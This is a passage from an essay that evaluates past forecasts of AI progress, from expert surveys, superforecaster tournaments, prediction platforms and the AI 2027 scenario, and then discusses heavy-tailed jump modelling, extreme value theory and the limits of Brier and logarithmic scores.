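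Even a long run of revisions in the same direction would be weaker evidence than it looks. Successive surveys draw on overlapping groups of people who read the same papers and use the same products, so one surprising model can shift all their forecasts at once. A stable median is even weaker evidence. The median date for HLMI barely changed from 2016 to 2022, which is consistent with both a good forecast and a group that had stopped updating. Only outcomes can distinguish between these explanations, and there are none yet for HLMI. If HLMI doesn't arrive by 2027, that will be little evidence about the accuracy of the 2023 respondents, because they gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then.

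## The record of superforecasters, expert panels and prediction platforms

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and many of their participants have a record of accurate forecasts. If the surveys went wrong because AI researchers lack forecasting skill, tournament forecasters should have done much better.

### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' low odds on an Olympiad gold came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade those who disagreed with them. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

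The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred. These were the Olympiad gold and scores on MATH (high-school mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
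| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results were as closely linked as those estimates allow, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because better language models raised scores on all four tests. The superforecasters still did poorly, but their record is closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

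Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

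Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favors both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule that extended the trend.

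### Contests on AI test scores

Forecasters had also underestimated AI test scores before the tournament. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. At the time, the best AI system scored 6.9% on MATH. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They also underestimated progress on a test of video understanding, but slightly overestimated it on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

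Google announced the MATH score, which came from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be, but this can't explain the whole miss. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit, and Minerva's 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, four years after the question closed.

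A suitable base rate might have helped. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on new tests often rise quickly, and that scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who used other new tests as the reference class would have given a 50% score on MATH a reasonable chance. The reader conceded that this was easier to see afterwards.

Forecasts for the following year were more mixed. Steinhardt registered personal predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well within them, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a July 2022 median of 72.5% against an actual score of 86.4% a year later. In log-odds, the best score had risen by 1.0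 in the previous year, and their median implied a further rise of only 0.2. Steinhardt had warned at the time that just combining two existing systems would give about 74%.

Metaculus also ran a larger tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Some of those overestimates reveal little about AI, because the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts depend on conference dates.

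The Metaculus forecasts were also too narrow. When they were too optimistic, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts were calibrated, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The group with the best recent record was not selected for skill. Around the start of 2025, 421 readers and followers of the website AI Digest answered its call to predict AI progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

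The table gives their median forecasts for four tests. The last column compares the actual gain with the forecast gain, both in log-odds, so 1 means the forecast was exactly right.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
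| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

On a fifth test, RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of a human expert in machine learning, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. For Steinhardt's first contest, the ratio used in the table was 1.9 on MMLU and 3.9 on MATH.

These forecasters were well informed about AI, but those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The median forecast fell furthest short on Cybench, where Epoch AI found that some forecasters had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

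The survey's largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. A factor of nearly 1.4 came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used old data for OpenAI. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the stated starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true one.

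Much of that growth continued existing trends. OpenAI had about $5.5 billion of the revenue at the end of 2024 and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, but Anthropic's revenue had been growing roughly tenfold a year. If OpenAI's had tripled, as many forecasters assumed for the whole group, and Anthropic's had grown tenfold again, the total would have been $25.5 billion. Applying one growth rate to the combined revenue understated how much the faster-growing company would add.

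The survey's forecasters erred in both directions on questions other than test scores. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

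### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Its members underestimated AI performance on some of the same tests by much more than the AI Digest group had.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most members. The score was already 40% by the end of 2025, in line with the median AI Digest forecast made months before Todd joined. It reached 94% by September 2026, a score Todd had not expected until about 2030.

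In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test set had only 15 problems. A reader noted that the best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so a few extra problems were enough to reach the score forecast for 2030.

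The panel's forecasts of time horizons show the error more clearly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert predicted a longest horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. The best measured model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

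Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches the long-run average, but the recent pace was faster. In the same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, down from the 5.5 months they had used before. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. Todd predicted six hours, and in October considered that on track.

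The panel's longer forecasts implied still slower growth. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts had extended the old trend to the end of 2026 and then apparently assumed growth would slow sharply.

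The panel also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

No one can yet score the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expected that agreement in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than experts had, but in this survey they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

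The institute behind LEAP first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a figure that has been widely cited. The blogger titotal showed that the institute had actually asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The two numbers can differ a lot. If an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% if it didn't, the expected share is 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but respondents may also have misread the question.

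### How base rates entered one superforecaster's forecasts

These medians don't show how much weight forecasters gave to base rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains two of his answers to the panel's questions.

The first was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. The survey supplied a starting figure of 0.27% for late 2024. Mayland looked at how other technologies had spread, decided that driverless cars were near the start of their rapid growth, and assumed that their share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He was extending a trend, and used past technologies only to judge whether it would continue. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027.

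Mayland's other example was the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. He rejected a base rate of one solution in 25 years, because most of the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated that the seven problems had been open for about 100 years on average. Mathematicians had solved one of them, and that record implies a chance of about 4% that at least one of the remaining six would be solved within five years.

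Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, ten times the base rate. He said he was most influenced by a statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He also asked himself how his forecast was most likely to be wrong, and concluded that he was probably underestimating AI. The median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters were about 20%, also well above the base rate. A base rate may have lowered these forecasts, but none of the forecasters simply adopted one.

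Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 because the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't recognize a solution until two years after its publication. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so that solution can't count before September 2028. The 2% forecast will probably score very well, even though AI produced a solution before 2027. Such scores are therefore a misleading measure of how well forecasters understood AI.

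### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some prominent forecasts were too fast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year but that their median dates were later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would happen more slowly than in the scenario.

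In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and the actual growth was slightly ahead of a typical run of the underlying model.

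Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. They had dropped some expired predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so part of the increase may come from that change. The scenario's account of mid-2026 did poorly because it described China merging its AI projects into a single national effort, which had not happened.

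The gap soon closed on at least one measure. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

Forecasters who revised their AGI dates in response to the slower progress of 2025 moved them in the wrong direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks several public forecasters. Only one of them, Todd, moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

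Company leaders also made predictions that did not come true by the dates they gave. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true.

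That success rate does not come from a fair sample, because the site chooses the "loudest" predictions. The site also counts a forecast that came true a few months late the same as one that was wrong by decades. Todd looked at the size of the delays, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. The verdict on Altman is also debatable, since Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar claim about AI agents in *AI 2027* to be fairly accurate.

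### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds two researchers gave in November 2021 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, gave it an 8% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought sudden leaps more likely, gave it at least 16%.

The result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by two to one. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view two-thirds of the weight, although Christiano cautioned that neither had thought about the question carefully enough to justify such a large change. A forecaster can also expect jumps without knowing where the next one will occur. Yudkowsky expected the future to be hard to predict, and he still put the probability of this event well below 50%.

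Christiano thought the question was a poor test of whether progress is smooth. Few people had worked on AI for proving theorems, so an unexpected advance there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. There was also almost no trend to extend. Even so, he said a gold might raise his probability of a very abrupt AI takeoff from 30% to 50%.

METR published its time-horizon trend only in 2025, so neither Christiano and Yudkowsky nor the tournament's participants could have used it. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that three doublings from a time horizon of 20 minutes give 160 minutes, well over the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. One commenter objected that calling a result predictable after the event invites people to adjust the method until it fits.

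### Sorting the misses by cause

The table attributes each of the main misses to an unforeseen jump, a trend that forecasters did not extend, or a trend that sped up. Some of these attributions are uncertain.

| Miss | Forecast | Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Unforeseen jump |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 72.5% | 86.4% | Trend not extended |
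| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Trend not extended |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Mostly a trend not extended |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Trend that sped up |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Trend that sped up |
| AI speeding up Anthropic's progress by at least 1.7 times, November 2026 | Less than 4% | Estimated at 1.7 times | Trend that sped up |
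| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters) | Gold in July 2025 | Unclear |

MATH is the clearest case of a jump. The best score rose by 2.6 in log-odds in the first year and by only 0.8 in the next. The researchers who created the test had found that making models larger helped very little, so the trend they could see did not point to a jump. Even after Minerva was announced, its result surprised many people. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their MATH forecast for 2024 at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had already reached. Steinhardt attributes this to their having missed the Minerva result. The original jump was hard to foresee, but forecasters could have avoided the later mistake by checking the latest score.

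Forecasters in the tournament may also have failed to extend the trend in training costs. Both the superforecasters and the experts expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted that the cost would probably exceed $1 billion by 2025. According to one reader of the full tournament report, the experts started with much higher figures but lowered them after discussions with the superforecasters.

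The panel's time-horizon forecast was wrong partly because forecasters did not extend a speed-up that was already visible when they answered. Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also gave too little weight to further acceleration, and at first treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings and therefore equal on a logarithmic scale.

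The best FrontierMath score, measured in log-odds, rose by about 0.8 during 2025 and by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. That is either a sharp acceleration or a jump, and two intervals are too few to tell which. The Olympiad gold is even harder to classify, because in 2022 there was no trend or measure that could have shown an acceleration or a jump. It may just have been a threshold crossing.

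### How well heavy tails explain the record

If heavy-tailed jumps were the main cause of forecasting errors, most forecasts would be about right or slightly too high, and a few would be enormously too low. Forecasters who fail to extend trends would instead be moderately too low on a consistent basis. Only six one-year forecasts from Steinhardt's first contest and the AI Digest survey can be compared with outcomes in log-odds. In those six, the actual gain was between 0.5 and 3.9 times the forecast gain. Four were too low by more than rounding error, and only the MATH forecast was too low by more than a factor of two. A mildly uneven distribution of gains could produce that spread, so a very heavy tail isn't needed to explain these errors.

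But the record contains far fewer separate surprises than questions that forecasters got wrong. The same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and reasoning models later raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. From 2021 to 2026, perhaps three developments account for most of the misses: the language models of 2022, the reasoning models from late 2024, and the acceleration of 2026. Three events are too few to estimate how heavy the tail is, even if each miss looks moderate.

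Selective attention makes the surprises seem more common than they were. People write articles about forecasts that failed badly, and scores on new tests have more room to rise than to fall. Forecasts on Metaculus's 69 questions showed no overall bias, and forecasters were much too optimistic about climate technology. Todd also says that forecasters, including himself, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026.

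Selection can't fully explain the misses, because tournament organizers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers. Forecasts of AI test scores were too low on balance in Steinhardt's first contest, the 2022 tournament, the Metaculus tournament and LEAP. The AI Digest survey came closest to an exception. Giving too little weight to a trend would tend to produce this kind of consistent error, and some forecasters have corrected it. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts was well calibrated, and Todd reports better results after fixing the two mistakes about growth rates and logarithmic scales. Better extrapolation would have helped much less if most of the misses had come from unpredictable jumps.

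The AI Futures Project's miss of November 2026 differs because its forecasters had extended the trend and allowed it to speed up. If METR's estimate is right, they either got the rate of acceleration wrong or gave too narrow a range for it. Errors in that rate compound, so the result can fall far outside the forecast without a jump in capability.

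## Building and scoring a forecast that allows for extreme outcomes

AI forecasters have mostly gone wrong by failing to extend a trend or by missing its acceleration, and occasionally by missing a jump. A forecast has to allow for a trend that continues, accelerates or jumps, and it has to be precise enough to test against later events.

### A forecasting procedure

The forecaster first chooses a scale for measuring capability, preferably the logarithm of a quantity with no nearby ceiling, such as task length. The forecaster then converts each gain into the number of years it would have taken at the past rate of progress.

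The procedure suits quantities with a numerical record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. He correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that write notes to themselves. His political predictions were less accurate. AI propaganda grew less than he expected, and the internet did not split into separate ideological networks. One essay is weak evidence, but nobody could have answered the political questions by extending a trend line.

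The next step is to extend the trend. Epoch AI calculated that doing this in September 2024 with its combined capability scale would have underestimated later progress only slightly. But extrapolation works only if the trend continues, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests comparing several trends, such as computing power, test scores and task length, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

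Forecasters can also extend a trend too readily. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on simulated epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until an intervention brings them down. The more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. They detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their range to match, but left the bottom where it was. This happened only when growth was fast and the pattern might break. A forecast for AI therefore needs to give some weight to a slowdown, such as the plateau that Ge and colleagues consider plausible, as well as to faster growth.

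The forecaster then takes a weighted average of the probabilities given by several growth rates and several reference classes for jumps. The classes might include AI Impacts' technology trends, Sempere's list and AI's own record. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that a mixture of distributions always has the tail of its heaviest-tailed member, however small that member's weight, so a forecaster who gives a heavy tail even a 5% chance of being right has a heavy-tailed forecast.

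The forecaster next adds a jump term, which consists of a yearly chance of a jump and a distribution of jump sizes. The forecaster should remove any past jumps from the data before fitting the trend line, or they will count twice, once in the trend and once in the jump term.

Finally, the forecaster updates on early signs. The AI Futures Project aims to revise its forecasts every quarter. One of its milestones is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's dates had moved only slightly further, although its model and evidence had improved.

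It helps to write down in advance which signs would change the forecast, and by how much, because almost any result can seem expected afterwards. Each note is a conditional forecast, which says how likely one event becomes if another happens. AI systems may eventually produce many of these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions but did significantly worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier.

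### Extreme value methods

The hardest part of the jump term is the distribution of sizes. Statisticians usually estimate such tails with extreme value theory, which models the largest cases separately from the rest. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe the standard method. The forecaster chooses a high threshold u and keeps only the cases above it. For a very wide range of distributions, the chance that one of these cases exceeds x is then approximately

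P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, where σ (sigma) sets the scale and γ (gamma) the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/γ. If γ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if γ is negative, outcomes have a firm upper limit. The forecaster estimates γ from the data, so they don't have to assume a heavy tail.

Suppose a forecaster has 200 past gains, of which 20 exceed the threshold, and estimates σ as 1. The gain that only one case in 1,000 exceeds is 1.8 units above the threshold if γ is −0.5, 4.6 units if γ is 0, and 18 units if γ is 0.5. But when the true γ is between 0 and 0.5, an estimate of it from 20 cases has a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the forecaster could not reliably tell whether that gain is 4.6 or 18 units above the threshold.

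Raising the threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer cases to fit, while lowering it adds ordinary cases for which the formula may not hold. Engelke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The fit uses only the cases above the threshold, so even a large data set may contain little information about its tail.

Epoch AI's index had only 16 steps between record scores from 2021 to 2025. Using the largest quarter of them leaves four cases, and the standard error of γ is then about 0.5 even if its true value is 0. The range within two standard errors of 0 runs from −1, where gains have a firm limit, to 1, where their mean is infinite. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) fitted the same distribution to 100 independent data sets of 400 cases each to show how much the estimates varied, but AI has only one history.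 The method also assumes that all the cases come from one unchanging process, and the pace of AI progress has changed at least once since 2021. For now, a forecaster can use the formula but has to choose γ mostly by judgment.

### A worked jump term

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for AI. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a single jump. Every jump is worth at least one year of progress at the past rate, and the median jump is worth 1.8 years.

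If the sizes follow a power law with α = 1.2, the chance of a jump of ten years or more in any given year is

0.10 × 10^(−1.2) = 0.10 × 0.063 ≈ 0.6%

An exponential tail with the same minimum and median gives

0.10 × e^(−0.887 × 9) = 0.10 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.003%

Both forecasts have the same frequency of jumps and the same typical jump size, but a jump of ten years or more is nearly 200 times as likely under the power law as under the exponential tail. Such jumps would provide 63% of all the progress expected from jumps under the power law, compared with about 0.2% under the exponential tail.

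The next table keeps the 10% yearly chance and the one-year minimum, and changes only α.

| Tail exponent (α) | Median jump | Yearly chance of 10 years or more | Yearly chance of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.3 years | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

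Data could hardly narrow this range. If the chance of a jump is 10% a year, a decade produces one jump on average. If that jump were worth 1.8 years, an α of 0.8 and an α of 3 would fit it about equally well, even though a ten-year jump is about 160 times more likely with an α of 0.8. Estimating α to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 144 jumps, or more than 1,400 years of data.

The last column also shows why the tail needs a cap. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about 1,000, but a hundred-year jump multiplies it by about 10^30, and few real quantities could grow that much. Even the exponential version becomes a power law, with an exponent of about 1.3, when jumps are measured in the quantity itself.

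To complete the forecast, the forecaster has to combine the jump term with uncertainty about ordinary growth. Suppose they assign a 20% chance to growth at half the past rate, 40% to the same rate, 30% to double the rate and 10% to triple the rate.

| Progress in one year, at the past rate | Growth rates only | With exponential jumps | With power-law jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 years' worth | 40% | 45% | 45% |
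| At least 5 years' worth | 0% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 0% | 0.015% | 0.8% |

The results depend almost entirely on the growth rates in the first row and on the shape of the tail in the last. For most questions about the next year or two, a forecaster will gain more by improving the estimate of the growth rate than by refining the tail.

The forecaster can use the same numbers to update. Suppose the year brings between 1.5 and 2.5 years' worth of progress. This could come from a doubled growth rate or from slower growth plus a small jump, but on these weights the doubled rate is about ten times as likely. The forecaster should therefore expect faster growth next year too, instead of treating the gain as a one-off.

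### What the Brier and logarithmic scores charge

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

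Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2% and another gives it 0.1%.

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 0.1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.038 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | 3.9 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

Suppose one forecast gives a rare event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 2%. If the event happens, the two forecasts get almost equally bad Brier scores, although the second gave the event 20 times the probability. A forecaster could improve their Brier score by as much by saying 65% instead of 60% about some other event that happens. Under the logarithmic score (using natural logs), the change from 60% to 65% improves the score by only 0.08, compared with 3.0 for the change from 0.1% to 2%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something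 that happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. After AI solved one in September, that forecast had a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0. A forecast of 20% would have had scores of 0.64 and 1.6.

The logarithmic and Brier scores both need many questions to rank forecasters of rare events. If such events happen 2% of the time, the forecaster who says 2% needs about 420 independent questions to build an expected lead of two standard errors under the logarithmic score, and about 870 under the Brier score.

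Grading only the forecasts made before something dramatic happened can make a worse forecaster look better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation in which one forecaster made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that forecaster's answer. Over 10,000 cases, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect this kind of grading have a reason to exaggerate the chance of disaster, since nobody checks their false alarms. Similarly, anyone who looks up old AI forecasts only after a breakthrough will give too much credit to people who predict one every year.

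### What scores can't detect

Researchers have tried to fix this with weighted scores, which cover every forecast but give large outcomes more weight. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no proper score, weighted or not, can reliably identify the correct tail. For any true distribution, if a heavier-tailed one exists, one can construct a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible.

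The proof mixes a little of the heavier tail into the true distribution. Suppose jump sizes follow the exponential tail from the example, but a forecaster gives the power law a weight of 0.1%. This worsens the expected logarithmic score by at most 0.001 per forecast. But the forecaster's probability that a jump exceeds 20 years is nearly 600 times too high, and that factor grows with jump size. Enough forecasts would eventually expose this mistake, but a smaller weight would take longer to detect, so no fixed number of forecasts can detect every wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

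Good overall calibration doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for extreme outcomes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

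Brehmer and Strokorb note that a score can still grade a forecast's high percentile, and also the average outcome beyond that percentile if the forecaster states both. Publishing both numbers requires the forecaster to be specific about the tail. In the jump example, the 95th percentile of jump size is 12 years under the power law, and the jumps beyond it average 73 years. Under the exponential tail, the figures are 4.4 and 5.5 years.

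Allen and colleagues propose two checks on tail forecasts. The first, occurrence, is whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as forecast. If 500 forecasts each gave a 2% chance of passing it, about ten outcomes should do so, and thirty would mean the forecast probabilities were too low. The second, severity, is how far beyond the threshold those outcomes go. They should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecast tail. If most land in its top tenth, the tail is too thin. Both checks are necessary because a forecast can pass one and fail the other.

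Both checks need many cases beyond the threshold. In the jump example, a century without a ten-year jump would cut the odds of the power law over the exponential tail by only about half, while a single ten-year jump would multiply them by nearly 200. Pooling forecasts of many AI tests would help less than it seems, because scores on those tests tend to rise together.

### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

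The limits of scoring are part of a long dispute over whether probability forecasts help with extreme risks at all. The dispute started as a collaboration between Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished yes-or-no bets from real exposures, where the size of the outcome matters, and warned that using such bets to insure against real exposures could be disastrous.

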